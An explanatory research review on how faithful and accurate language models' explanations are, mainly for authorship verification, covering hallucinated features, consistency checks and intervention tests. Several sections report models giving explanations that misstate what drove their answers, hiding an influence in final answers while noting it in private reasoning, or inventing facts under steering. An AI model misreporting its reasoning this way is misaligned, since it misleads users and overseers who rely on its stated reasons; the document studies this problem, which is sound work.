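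The study itself offers two other explanations. First, the model may have been repeating examples from the prompt that produced the training data. That prompt lists "hyphen, brackets, colon, comma, parenthesis, quotation mark" as examples of punctuation, and the faulty entry with eight claims names nearly the same marks: commas, parentheses, quotation marks, dashes and colons. Second, the researchers ran short of memory and cut the input to 1,280 tokens when they trained Llama. If GPT-4-Turbo had mentioned a bracket in the text they cut, Llama would have learned to mention a bracket it could not see.

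CAVE and GPT-4-Turbo are both old, but a related task provides some indirect evidence on current models. Desai and colleagues asked models to name the AI model that had written a text. Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon all associated the same punctuation habits with each company. They described OpenAI's models as using curly quotation marks and leaving out the comma before "and" in a list, Google's as mixing curly and straight quotation marks, and Anthropic's as putting spaces around dashes. Distinguishing curly from straight quotation marks requires finer discrimination than noticing a bracket.

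The features these models cited presumably depended on the texts. The models don't seem to have recognised the company by other means and then just listed habits they associated with it. Opus 5.5 and Argon attributed to Claude most texts by Kimi K2, a Chinese model, and nearly all texts by its successor, Kimi K3. Yet they cited far more of Claude's traits in the K3 texts, and the traits Argon noted there included the spaced dashes. If the models had only been listing Claude's habits to justify the attribution, they should have cited them equally often in both sets of texts.

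This suggests that the strongest models of late 2026 can detect fine details of punctuation, but it doesn't give an error rate. A model that usually notices spaced dashes may still report a bracket that isn't in a particular text. A direct test would use a program to count the punctuation marks in each text and compare the counts with the model's explanation.

### False explanations of correct verdicts

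*I know myself better, but not really greatly* (Ji, Guo and colleagues, 2025) studied explanations in another related task, deciding whether a person or a language model wrote a text. The researchers asked six models for a verdict and a detailed explanation. Three of the co-authors, all computer science undergraduates, then judged a sample of the explanations as correct or incorrect. They agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.84 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, with a maximum of 1).

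GPT-4o correctly identified 78 of 100 human texts, but the annotators rejected its explanation for 37 of those 78. For machine-written texts, they rejected only 13 of the 64 explanations that accompanied correct verdicts. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2-72B had similar problems. Across all three models, the annotators rejected 35% of the explanations for correct verdicts and 81% of those for wrong ones.

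Not all of these explanations described the texts falsely. Ji and colleagues divide the errors into three classes:

- **inaccurate features**, where the model relies on vague or irrelevant characteristics
- **hallucinations**, where the text lacks the feature or contradicts the description
- **incorrect reasoning**, where the model draws the wrong conclusion from the features.

Hallucinated features are absent from the text, but the most frequent error was citing vague or irrelevant features, many of which may well have been present. We therefore can't tell from the 37 rejected explanations how often GPT-4o invented a feature.

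Explanation errors fell by 13.3% when the models could also answer "undecided". A model that must choose has to give reasons even when the text provides few, so it may give bad ones. CAVE was more constrained, since it had to give a yes-or-no verdict and write something under all eight headings. The six models that Ji and colleagues tested date from 2024 and were poor at the task itself, so newer models may give better explanations.

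### Checking one rationale by hand

The sample sheet contains a complete rationale and the two blog posts it describes, so readers can check both CAVE's work and the scoring. The posts are by different people. In the first, the writer describes an ordinary day, with khaki pants, a 5:35 train, and pop tarts and pears for breakfast. In the second, the writer invites friends to an event organised by a group called RICE.

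The first step is to split the rationale into small claims, each about one text or one comparison. These fall into three kinds:

- **Countable claims** concern things like punctuation marks, capital letters and sentence length. A program can settle them once someone has decided exactly what to count.
- **Quotable claims** say that a text contains a particular word or phrase. An exact search of that text settles them.
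- **Matters of judgement**, such as tone, need the opinion of independent readers.

Here are some of CAVE's claims, checked against the posts:

| Claim | Kind | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both texts use full stops and commas | Countable | True |
| Both texts use ellipses | Countable | False: none in the first, one in the second |
| The first text uses parentheses | Countable | False: neither text has any |
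| Colons are less common in the second text | Countable | Depends on the rule: four against three, or one against three without clock times |
| Both texts mix short and long sentences | Countable | True on any reasonable definition |
| The second text has "RICE" in capitals | Quotable | True: it occurs twice |
| The second text has "URL" in capitals | Quotable | False: it has "urlLink" three times |
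| The first text is casual and somewhat contemplative | Judgement | Accepted on the sample sheet |
| The second text is more enthusiastic | Judgement | Accepted on the sample sheet |

The checker should decide which colons count before counting them, because someone who has seen the counts could choose a rule that makes the claim true or false. The first blogger mentions three times of day, such as 4:30. CAVE's claim that the second text has fewer colons is true only if the colons in those times count. Without them, the second text has three times as many colons as the first.

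The search for "URL" must be case-sensitive, or it will match "urlLink" and wrongly confirm the claim. "urlLink" is apparently a marker the blogging platform put in place of a link, so it isn't evidence of how the author writes.

The sample sheet that showed the annotators how to score contains mistakes. It lists ellipses among the invented details without noting that the second text has one, in "war... etc." It deducts half a mark under capitals because "url" isn't capitalised, but gives full marks under abbreviations to an entry that also says the second text contains "URL". Most of the texts the annotators then read were also much longer than the two posts in the sample, since documents in the three collections average about 1,000 tokens. People who scan long texts for small details will miss some, so the details column probably contains errors in both directions. A later study could avoid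 these oversights by using a program to check every countable claim.

For matters of judgement, it helps to withhold the rationale from readers at first, because someone who has just read that a text is "contemplative" may find it so. The checker could remove the labels from CAVE's two descriptions of tone and ask readers to match each description to a text. Readers would have no trouble with these two posts. If they did no better than chance on another pair, the descriptions would be too vague to be informative, even if nobody would call them false.

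Checking every claim still doesn't reveal what the model left out. The most obvious difference in punctuation between the two posts is that the second has three exclamation marks and the first has none, but CAVE's punctuation entry doesn't mention this. Ramnath and colleagues say that they did not train CAVE for completeness and that even human evaluators find completeness hard to judge. They also looked at blog pairs on which the PromptAV prompt had succeeded and CAVE had failed. The two methods described tone and writing style similarly, but they sometimes picked out different idioms or acronyms and so reached different verdicts, even though the features each one listed may all have been in the texts.

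The researchers propose to reduce invented details by training the model with a reward for entries that a second model finds to be supported by the documents. This could help with descriptions that a program can't check by counting. For brackets and colons, a count would take less compute and be safer, because the second model might make the same mistakes as the first.

### Exact quotations

Desai and colleagues require exact quotations, which makes part of this checking easier, and the examples they print are encouraging. Fable 5.2 quotes "mistook greatness with size" from a story and "primarily a wellbeing researcher" from a peer review, and both phrases appear in the excerpts printed alongside. Opus 5.5 quotes "a catterpillar, anomonoyous and free" from a poem, with misspellings that a model paraphrasing from a general impression would probably have corrected. But these examples were selected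 by the researchers, so they can't show how often quotations are wrong.

Their large-scale test of explanations measures whether different models make the same observations, not whether the described features are present in the texts. Opus 5.5 judged the overlap between explanations that three models, including itself, gave for about 2,850 documents. For observations about prose, the overlap between two models averaged between 0.74 and 0.81, where 1 would mean that each made all the points the other made. This is some evidence that the features are present, because models that invented details at random would rarely invent the same ones. But the models could still share a mistaken expectation about what AI prose looks like.

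The judge was given the explanations but not the documents, so it could not detect false quotations. It also treated two observations as the same point even when they quoted different passages. Two people audited its work on up to 32 documents, but they assessed whether it had matched the observations properly rather than whether the quotations were accurate. Two models could therefore reach an agreement of 0.8 even if some of their quotations were inexact.

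A program could measure the match rate with little more than a search for each quotation in its document. It would have to allow for omissions the model marked. It might also have to treat curly and straight quotation marks as the same, since a model can change one into the other while copying. It shouldn't do this when the observation is about the quotation marks themselves.

An exact quotation shows only that the passage is in the text. A search would find "Relly", for example, but the word is capitalized, so it is a bad example of missing capitals. One quoted semicolon doesn't show that a writer uses semicolons often, or more often than the other writer does. No quotation can support a claim that neither text contains a semicolon, so the reader has to search both texts in full to check it.

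## What does agreement between explanation and verdict show?

A rationale can describe two texts correctly and still contradict its verdict. Ramnath and colleagues print a reply to the PromptAV prompt that lists differences in punctuation, tone and sentence structure, concludes that two people probably wrote the texts, and then gives a score of 0.8. The score is meant to be the likelihood that one person wrote both texts, so a program that reads only the score would record "same author". According to the end of the reply, 0.8 was the model's confidence that different people wrote them. Such errors can make a method look more accurate than it is. Among 88 blog pairs that PromptAV got right and CAVE got wrong, the researchers found some that counted as correct for PromptAV only because the score was misread.

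With CAVE's labelled form, a program can catch contradictions like this one. Ramnath and colleagues call their measure of agreement Cons-R-L.

### Counting the labels

A reply is consistent under Cons-R-L if it passes two tests:

- **Score:** the score must be at least 0.5 if the verdict is YES, and at most 0.5 if it is NO.
- **Labels:** the labels that match the verdict, plus the MAYBEs, must outnumber the labels that oppose it.

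The published figure is the share of replies that pass both tests. In the researchers' example, which compares two film reviews, the form has two YES labels, four NOs and two MAYBEs, with a score of 0.375 and a verdict of NO. It passes both tests because the score is below 0.5 and the NOs and MAYBEs together outnumber the YESes. With a verdict of YES, it would have failed both, because the score is below 0.5 and the YESes and MAYBEs together only tie with the NOs, four to four.

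There are always eight labels, so a form passes the label test if no more than three of them oppose the verdict. This limit is lenient. A form with three YESes, three NOs and two MAYBEs passes the label test for either verdict, by five to three. If that form's score is exactly 0.5, it passes all of Cons-R-L for either verdict. A form with a NO verdict can pass the label test with one NO, three YESes and four MAYBEs. If a model filled in the labels at random, with equal chances of YES, NO and MAYBE, 74% of its forms would pass the label test whatever the verdict.

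### Near-perfect consistency, modest accuracy

Each cell gives consistency first, then accuracy on the same 1,000 pairs:

| Model using CAVE's form | Film reviews | Blogs | Fan fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo, no examples | 0.86 (67.6%) | 0.73 (57.7%) | 0.67 (52.2%) |
| GPT-4-Turbo, with examples | 0.94 (71.3%) | 0.97 (64.0%) | 0.86 (61.7%) |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with examples | 0.98 (53.8%) | 0.99 (62.3%) | 0.93 (48.1%) |
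| CAVE | 0.99 (74.1%) | 1.00 (60.6%) | 0.99 (62.6%) |

On blogs, CAVE gave about 394 wrong verdicts, nearly all with a matching score and labels. A reader therefore can't use consistency to tell CAVE's right verdicts from its wrong ones. On fan fiction, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model not trained on CAVE's data, was 93% consistent but no more accurate than chance.

When GPT-4-Turbo was given no examples, most of its consistency failures were probably the same formatting errors that lowered its accuracy. On film reviews, 47 replies broke the format and 59 gave MAYBE as the final verdict, which always counts as a failure. If the replies that broke the format also counted as inconsistent, these 106 make up about three-quarters of the roughly 140 failures. The proportion is similar on the other two collections. Real contradictions between a clear verdict and its reasons would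 then account for only 3% to 8% of replies, and CAVE's higher consistency would come mainly from following the format.

In the training data that GPT-4-Turbo generated, every contradiction was a NO answer with a score above 0.5, and these scores averaged about 0.63. Those answers may not be mistakes. The prompt calls for moderate strictness, and someone who wants strong evidence before declaring a common author could reasonably answer NO at 0.63. Cons-R-L counts them as contradictions because it uses a fixed threshold of 0.5.

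Low consistency can still be a useful warning. When the researchers trained CAVE on blogs and tested it on fan fiction, its consistency fell to 0.77 and its accuracy to 45.3%. When they trained it on film reviews, its consistency on fan fiction stayed at 0.99 and its accuracy was 61.2%.

The reasons given for wrong verdicts might also differ recognisably from those given for right ones, even when they fit the verdict. Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, looked for such a difference in the related tasks of judging whether film reviews were positive and sorting news stories and encyclopedia entries by subject. Simple word-based classifiers identified the words that counted for or against a category. When the language model DeepSeek-R1 was wrong, its explanations mentioned more of the words that counted against.

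Patil takes this as evidence that explanations are not just made up after the verdict. But Patil describes calculating each word's direction from the category that the classifier chose. If the classifier is right and DeepSeek-R1 is wrong, any word that supports DeepSeek-R1's answer may well count as contradicting evidence. A model whose explanations only supported its own wrong answers would then produce the same pattern.

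### Training a model to agree with itself

Ramnath and colleagues trained CAVE on replies that had passed the Cons-R-L consistency check. They first removed replies with a faulty structure or score, then used the check to remove another 28% of the film-review replies, 13% of the blog replies and 25% of the fan-fiction replies. The training data therefore contained no forms whose labels and verdict disagreed, and CAVE learned to produce forms in which they matched.

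A model's labels can agree with its verdict because it added up the labels to reach the verdict, or because it chose the verdict first and then picked labels to fit. Both processes could produce the same labels and verdict, and Cons-R-L would then give them the same score.

An explanation can agree with the verdict even when the verdict comes first, as it does in InstructAV. Hu and colleagues filtered InstructAV's training data with a phrase search, which is a looser check than Cons-R-L because an explanation can contain "written by the same author" regardless of what is in the paragraphs under its eleven headings.

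Even when a model writes its reasoning before its answer, it may have already settled on the answer. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five small open models on four other tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a sentence about sport was plausible. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity just before it began to reason. On most tasks, the probes ranked a random "yes" case above a random "no" case more than 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The probes did worse on logical deduction, where written reasoning generally helped the models most.

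The researchers then pushed the internal activity towards the opposite answer while the model wrote, which often changed the answer. Sometimes the model invented a fact to support the new answer, for example that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player. At other times it stated true facts and drew a conclusion that did not follow. A consistency check could catch the faulty conclusion, but only a check against the facts would expose the invented fact, because it makes the explanation more consistent.

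These experiments don't show how often models choose an authorship verdict in advance. The push continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have changed the answer directly. In the one reasoning model that Cox and colleagues tried, the probes predicted answers with some success, but pushing seldom changed them. Still, the results show that a coherent argument can accompany an answer it didn't produce.

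### Where the MAYBEs fall

Ramnath and colleagues defend Cons-R-L with an analysis of GPT-4-Turbo's training replies. Those that passed were usually far from the threshold, with average scores of 0.86 to 0.89 for YES verdicts and 0.18 to 0.33 for NO verdicts. MAYBEs made up 16% to 22% of the labels counted in favour of a YES verdict and 25% to 39% of those counted in favour of a NO. So most accepted replies probably didn't depend on the rule's leniency, though the averages can't rule out that some did.

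The researchers also argue that MAYBEs reflect real uncertainty. The share of MAYBEs in a form correlated with how close its score was to 0.5, at 0.66 for film reviews, 0.80 for blogs and 0.60 for fan fiction. But arithmetic could produce much of this correlation. If the model usually calculates its score from its labels, counting each MAYBE as half a YES, as it may have done in the film-review example, each additional MAYBE tends to pull the score towards 0.5 whether or not the model is uncertain. A better test would be whether verdicts with more MAYBEs are wrong more often.

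The MAYBEs are also very unevenly distributed. These are the percentages of training replies in which each category ended in MAYBE:

| Style category | Film reviews | Blogs | Fan fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuation | 68.4 | 60.2 | 59.4 |
| Abbreviations and acronyms | 26.6 | 44.5 | 29.1 |
| Special characters and capitals | 21.2 | 23.9 | 20.7 |
| Expressions and idioms | 24.6 | 14.4 | 23.2 |
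| Sentence structure | 28.0 | 9.8 | 18.8 |
| Any other relevant aspect | 17.5 | 8.6 | 8.8 |
| Writing style | 6.5 | 5.9 | 7.1 |
| Tone and mood | 5.1 | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| Average | 24.7 | 21.8 | 21.8 |

Tone and writing style nearly always get a clear answer, although they are largely matters of judgement, while punctuation, which a program can count, usually doesn't. A model that already leans towards a verdict can easily support it by calling both texts "casual" or one slightly more reflective than the other. The table shows that much of the agreement Cons-R-L measures rests on labels that are hard to check, but not that GPT-4-Turbo fitted those labels to its verdicts. Tone and writing style also overlap, so a single difference in formality can produce two NOs.

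More cautious labels would make the label test easier to pass, because a form with five MAYBEs passes whatever the other three labels are. CAVE's annotators thought that a difference in subject matter, or a lack of acronyms in both texts, should lead to MAYBE. Using MAYBE in those cases would have made CAVE's labels more sensible, but fewer of them could have opposed the verdict.

### Reasons that would fit either verdict

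Cons-R-L is calculated from the labels alone, not the sentences before them. In one InstructAV explanation, a reason given for attributing both texts to the same author is that "Both texts use a mix of compound and simple sentences." This agrees with the verdict, but it is also true of most pairs of texts by different people.

Zhao and Daumé (2025), in *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness*, propose a stricter test, which asks whether an explanation supports the verdict more than its opposite. They use a related task, detecting fake hotel and product reviews. In one of their examples, GPT-4 cites a review's very positive language both as a reason to call it genuine and as a reason to call it fake. Their measure is:

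consistency = log-odds of the verdict with the explanation − log-odds of the verdict without it

The model itself supplies the probabilities. Suppose it gives "genuine" a probability of 60% after reading a review, and 75% after also reading the explanation. The odds rise from 1.5 to 3, so the explanation scores log 2, or about 0.69. If the probability stays at 60%, the explanation scores zero.

Between 62% and 86% of the explanations from Llama-2, Mistral and Yi-1.5 failed this test. Zhao and Daumé conclude that these explanations are also unfaithful, but a faithful explanation can fail too. The model has already read the review when it gives the first probability. If very positive language has decided its answer by then, an explanation that mentions that language may be faithful and still leave the probability unchanged.

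Training can improve this kind of agreement much more easily than it can improve faithfulness. Zhao and Daumé trained models to prefer their most consistent explanations, which raised consistency by 43% to 292%. To estimate faithfulness, they trained a second model on the first one's answers and explanations, then measured how well it predicted the first model's answers to new reviews. Its predictions improved by only 1.5% to 9.7%. These percentages are on different scales and aren't directly comparable, but they show that a large gain in consistency doesn't guarantee a large gain in faithfulness.

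In *Decodable but Not Faithful*, Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) give a more extreme example from very small models that explain code. They trained the models so that a simple classifier could recover the correct claim about the code from the models' internal activity during the explanation. The classifier succeeded 98.6% of the time, and the models' short formal claims were correct, but the fluent prose around those claims described unrelated algorithms. Larger models may not fail so badly, but CAVE's filter also didn't check what the sentences said.

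*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) argues that agreement among a model's outputs is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, since a model may produce its answer and its explanation by different internal processes. A faithful explanation can also fail Cons-R-L. Suppose two texts share a very rare misspelling but differ in tone, idioms, punctuation and sentence structure. A model might rightly give the misspelling more weight than everything else, answer YES, and accurately report its reasons as one YES label and four NOs. This explanation would fail Cons-R-L because the rule weights all eight categories equally.

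Ramnath and colleagues acknowledge that the check assumes equal weights, and they suggest weighting the categories differently for each pair. With equal weights, a failed check means the labels can't be read as a simple vote for the verdict, but it doesn't establish that the verdict is wrong or that the explanation is unfaithful. A filter that discards every failed form will also discard explanations that rest on one strong piece of evidence.

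## Did the stated reasons affect the verdict?

Huang and colleagues write that their approach to authorship shows "how various linguistic features influence these predictions". This causal claim can't be established by comparing the accuracy of different prompts, or by checking that the cited features are in the texts and support the verdict. An intervention, which changes a cited feature and asks for a new verdict, tests the claim more directly.

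As of December 2026, no intervention test of authorship verification rationales appears to have been published, and searches of recent preprints found none. It is therefore unknown whether these rationales reflect what decided the verdict. Researchers have run such tests on explanations in other tasks, including the related task of telling human writing from AI writing.

### Deleting the cited words

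The simplest intervention is to delete the words that an explanation cites. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) discusses two popular measures, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. In their usual form, both are differences between probabilities:

comprehensiveness = P(verdict | whole input) − P(verdict | input without the cited words)

loss of sufficiency = P(verdict | whole input) − P(verdict | cited words only)

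Suppose a model gives "same author" a probability of 0.90 for two texts. The probability falls to 0.50 without the idioms that the model's rationale cites, and to 0.85 when the model sees only those idioms. The first drop, called comprehensiveness, is 0.40, so the idioms mattered. The second, called sufficiency, is only 0.05, so they were almost enough on their own. A faithful explanation should have a large first drop and a small second one.

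The same paper notes that researchers use human explanations as the gold standard for machine ones, although explanations that resemble human ones may not score well on these measures. A rationale could cite exactly what a linguist would cite and still fail both tests.

*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka, 2025) tested language models' explanations of their own answers by redacting words. The model classified a text, for example as positive or negative, and then named the one word that had mattered most. The researchers replaced that word with a "redacted" marker, gave the edited text to the model in a new session, and counted the explanation as faithful if the answer changed. On tweets, 12% of explanations from the smaller version of Tulu-2, an open model built on Llama 2, passed this test, as did 14%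 from the larger version.

These rates look dismal, but a perfect explanation wouldn't have scored very high either. The researchers also redacted each word in turn and measured its influence:

influence(word) = P(answer | whole text) − P(answer | text with the word redacted)

Redacting the most influential word changed the answer for only 34% of tweets with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For most tweets, no single word decided the answer, so even a truthful one-word explanation would have failed this test. Measuring the change in probability is more informative than counting changed verdicts, especially for authorship, where verdicts probably depend on many small clues in longer texts.

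Explanations that cite many words have the opposite advantage, because deleting more of a text is more likely to change the answer whether or not those words mattered. Doi and colleagues therefore mostly compare explanations with the same number of words. A CAVE rationale comments on eight style categories, so deleting everything it mentions might leave little of either text.

Deletion is also awkward when the evidence is a similarity between two texts. The rationale for the kettle and train texts cites a semicolon in each. If we replace both semicolons with full stops, the texts still match in punctuation, which the model may still treat as a similarity. If we replace only one, we turn a similarity into a difference, which may count against a common author. These edits measure different things, so a careful study would report both. A redaction marker would be worse than either edit, since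 it would add a conspicuous difference if it appeared in one text and a conspicuous similarity if it appeared in both.

### Rewriting a feature

A counterfactual edit replaces a feature with a plausible alternative, so the text stays complete. Matton and colleagues used one in their nursing example. GPT-3.5 chose the female candidate in 74% of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders but kept their ages and skills the same, it chose the other candidate, who was now the woman, in 70% of trials.

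*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) automated this kind of experiment. An AI investigator looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's replies, proposes causes and tests them with 5 to 15 edits to the prompt. In one case, 26 of 30 replies from Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of numbers that a short piece of code could return. The code's parameter names, "max" and "min", had apparently misled the model, since only 1 of 30 replies contained the mistake after the investigator renamed them "a" and "b".

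The investigator also records edits that made no difference. A good explanation should predict these too. Karvonen and colleagues count an edit as changing a behaviour if the behaviour's frequency moves by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the frequency moves by at most 15, leaving out the cases in between. By this standard, a rationale that cites semicolons would do well if replacing them made "same author" verdicts much rarer and replacing features it doesn't cite had little effect.

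Models can also make the edit themselves. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models had to edit a text so that their own answer would change. Keeping the original answer in the conversation gave the most faithful edits in 12 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. As with deletion, the most human-like edits weren't always the most faithful.

### Comparing effects with citations

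Testing only the cited features can't reveal what an explanation leaves out. Matton and colleagues therefore try to edit every concept in the input, whether or not the explanation mentions it. A concept is something like "the candidates' ages", which may take several words to express. They calculate two numbers for each concept. The first is its causal effect:

CE(x, C) = average over alternative values c′ of D<sub>KL</sub>( P(answer | x with C changed to c′) ‖ P(answer | x) )

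Here *x* is the original question, and D<sub>KL</sub> is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the edit leaves the answer probabilities unchanged and grows as they move apart. The second number is the effect that the explanations imply:

EE(x, C) = average over the original and edited questions of P(explanation implies that C influenced the answer)

In practice, EE is the share of explanations that cite the concept as an influence. The faithfulness of the explanations for a question is the correlation between the two numbers across its concepts:

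F(x) = Pearson correlation of CE(x, C) and EE(x, C)

A score of 1 means that the more a concept affects the verdict, the more often explanations cite it, in exact proportion. A score of −1 means the reverse, and a score near 0 means that how often explanations cite a concept has little to do with its effect.

The researchers tested three models on 30 questions about social bias and 30 about medicine. GPT-4o acted as an assistant. It listed the concepts in each question, wrote the edited versions and judged which concepts each explanation treated as influential. The edits removed a concept or, in the bias questions only, swapped it between the two people described. Each model answered every version 50 times. Because 50 answers still give noisy estimates, the researchers used a statistical model that pools information across similar concepts, on the assumption that gender, for instance, has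 an effect of similar size in different questions. These are the average scores, with 90% credible intervals:

| Model | Social bias questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The intervals overlap too much to rank the models, all of which date from 2024 or earlier. But the scores are all positive, so the explanations carried some information about what influenced the answers. This was true even for the bias questions, which other researchers had designed to provoke unfaithful explanations.

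The individual concepts are more revealing than the averages. One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping at a library bake sale and asks who is "generally incompetent". GPT-4o nearly always answered that this couldn't be determined, and its explanations always discussed what the men were doing. That concept had an effect of only 0.03, while the men's wealth, which the explanations never mentioned, had an effect of 0.64. When the researchers removed the information about their wealth, GPT-4o often chose the man who was asking for help with the measurements. The mention of wealth had apparently made it cautious, although its explanations cited the ambiguity of the question as the reason.

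Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave similarly misleading explanations for a medical question about a patient who had collapsed. The patient's mental state on arrival had an effect of 0.32, the largest of any concept, but the explanations never mentioned it. They always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07. Vital signs are a sound basis for a medical decision, so a doctor reading the explanation would have no reason to doubt it.

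### A worked example

To see how this would work for authorship, suppose that a model compares two blog posts about beekeeping and gives "same author" a probability of 0.80. A tester edits one feature of one post at a time, asks again, and counts how often the model's rationales cite each feature. All the figures are invented:

| Edit | New probability of "same author" | Change | Share of rationales citing the feature |
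|---|---|---|---|
| Replace semicolons with full stops | 0.78 | 0.02 | 1.0 |
| Put idioms into plain words | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.6 |
| Make the wry tone neutral | 0.79 | 0.01 | 1.0 |
| Change the topic from bees to bicycles | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0 |

The correlation can be worked out by hand. The changes average 0.195 and the citation rates 0.65. Subtract these averages from each row's figures, multiply the two results for each row, and add up the products to get −0.327. Then divide by the square root of the sum of squares for the changes (0.1609) times the sum of squares for the citation rates (0.67), which is 0.328:

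r = −0.327 ÷ 0.328 ≈ −1.00

The topic affected the verdict most, but it appears in none of the rationales. They all include punctuation and tone, which hardly affected it. Every statement in the rationales could still be true of the posts, and every reason could support the verdict.

The example uses simple changes in probability, whereas Matton and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With their measure, the four effects are about 0.001, 0.16, 0.0003 and 0.58, and the correlation is −0.99, so the simplification makes little difference here.

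A high correlation can also hide how rarely explanations mention an influential feature, because it reflects only relative sizes. A model that cited the topic in 4% of its rationales, idioms in 2% and the other features never would score almost exactly 1, even though it rarely mentioned the topic. In the bake sale question, GPT-3.5's explanations scored 0.72 although they cited the men's wealth, which had an effect of 0.28, only 2% of the time. The score was high because they always cited what the men were doing, which had an even larger effect. Any study that reports the correlation should therefore also report the effects and citation rates.

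CAVE's form would need a different way of counting citations, because CAVE has to comment on all eight categories. If every comment counts as a citation, each category has a citation rate of 1.0 and the correlation is undefined. A tester could instead count a category as cited only if its label supports the verdict. Desai and colleagues' explanation format would be easier to test, because the model selects which features to cite.

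### Training models to report what influenced them

Doi and colleagues also tried to make explanations more faithful. They built explanations from the most influential word in each text, then trained Tulu-2 on 50,000 of them. On tweets, the larger model's success rate rose from 14% to 26% for naming that word and from 30% to 60% for rewriting the text so that its answer would change. Training on the correct classifications brought little or no improvement, so the gain came from learning about the model's own behaviour.

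The training didn't always help. When the smaller model had to name a word that had determined how it classified a news story, its success rate fell from 25% to 20%. The larger model also got slightly worse at two of the three kinds of explanation when the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The improvement on tweets carried over to explanations that named several words, which are closer to an authorship rationale. But a model can't name or redact a "wry tone" the way it can a word, and nobody has shown that the method works for that kind of reason.

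Newer models have similar problems. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) asked eleven frontier models factual questions, sometimes with an answer suggested by the user. Each reply had to end with a line stating what information the answer relied on. The researchers then asked each question four more times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model had originally given the suggested answer but gave it at most once in the four repeats. They counted it as not influential if the model had not originally given the suggested answer, or if it gave that answer in at least three of the repeats. They left out the cases in between.

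When a user's suggestion influenced the verdict, nine of the eleven models acknowledged it only 1% to 31% of the time. GPT-5 mini did so 71% of the time, but it also credited 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference. GPT-5.5 distinguished the two better, crediting 55% of influential suggestions and 23% of non-influential ones. The researchers' summary measure, balanced accuracy, averages the share of influential suggestions that a model credits and the share of non-influential ones that it leaves out. Guessing gives 0.50. GPT-5.5 scored (0.55 + 0.77) ÷ 2 = 0.66, and no other frontier model did better.

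A model may also acknowledge an influence in its private reasoning without telling the user. Zhou and colleagues trained a model to acknowledge influential suggestions while it reasoned. By the same measure, its reasoning then scored 0.74, but its final answers scored 0.50, no better than guessing. Similarly, a verification model could note in its private reasoning that both posts are about bees but give the user a rationale about semicolons.

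Training the final statement directly worked much better. The researchers trained each model on its own replies, after using the results of the removal test to correct only the line about what it had relied on. This raised the balanced accuracy of four open models from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90. The trained models still made mistakes, mostly by crediting a suggestion because it matched an answer they would have given anyway. When the training included only users' suggestions, the models got worse at reporting the influence of other sources, such as retrieved documents.

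These experiments have an advantage over authorship tests because the influence is a separate piece of text that researchers can remove. Karvonen and colleagues warn that results from planted hints may not carry over to other settings, and cite a method that gained 35 points with hints but only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions. They also trained models to predict whether a specific edit would change their own behaviour, and this skill carried over to new kinds of prompts. Training models to explain their behaviour in open-ended prose had weaker and more mixed results. Since authorship rationales are open-ended prose, it may be more promising to train models to answer questions like "Would your verdict change if the semicolons were full stops?" than to train them to write better rationales.

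Looking inside the model can't yet replace testing edits. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI predictor three tools for interpreting a model's internal activity, but none helped it predict the effects of edits better than reading the conversation alone. They also found that a reasoning model's visible reasoning was sometimes unfaithful and often didn't make the cause of its behaviour easy to predict.

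### Dates in explanations of AI detection

The closest direct evidence for authorship comes from the human-or-AI task, in which Desai and colleagues had models judge a text's ideas and prose separately. In 9.5% of its explanations for fully human texts, Claude Opus 5.5 argued that a date showed the text predated language models. This reason concerns content rather than style, but it is easy to test.

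The researchers took the 190 documents in a sample of 860 that mentioned a year, changed every year to 2026 apart from those in web addresses and identifiers, and asked four models to judge both versions. They also reran the unchanged documents to find out how many verdicts would change anyway. These are the numbers of changed verdicts out of 190:

| Model | Ideas: years changed | Ideas: rerun only | Prose: years changed | Prose: rerun only |
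|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 30 | 11 | 22 | 15 |

For the first three models, changing the years had no more effect than asking again. It had more effect on DeepSeek, where 29 of the 30 changed verdicts about ideas went from human to AI, and accuracy on ideas fell from 84.7% to 69.5%. A reader who saw Opus and DeepSeek make the same argument about a date could not tell that dates affected DeepSeek's verdicts more.

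The test used all 190 documents that mentioned a year, whether or not an explanation cited it, so it doesn't isolate the cases where one did. Still, if the 9.5% rate held for the sample's 229 fully human texts, Opus cited a date for about 22 of them. If the date had decided all of those verdicts, about 22 should have changed, but at most four did. In most of these cases, Opus must have had enough other evidence to reach the same verdict.

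Some mentions of a date may still be faithful. Opus could list a date as weak evidence, and the date could have made it more confident without changing its answer. The test counted only changes between "human" and "AI". A stricter version would use only the documents for which Opus cited a date, compare its estimates of the AI share before and after the edit, and look separately at the documents for which it called the date decisive.

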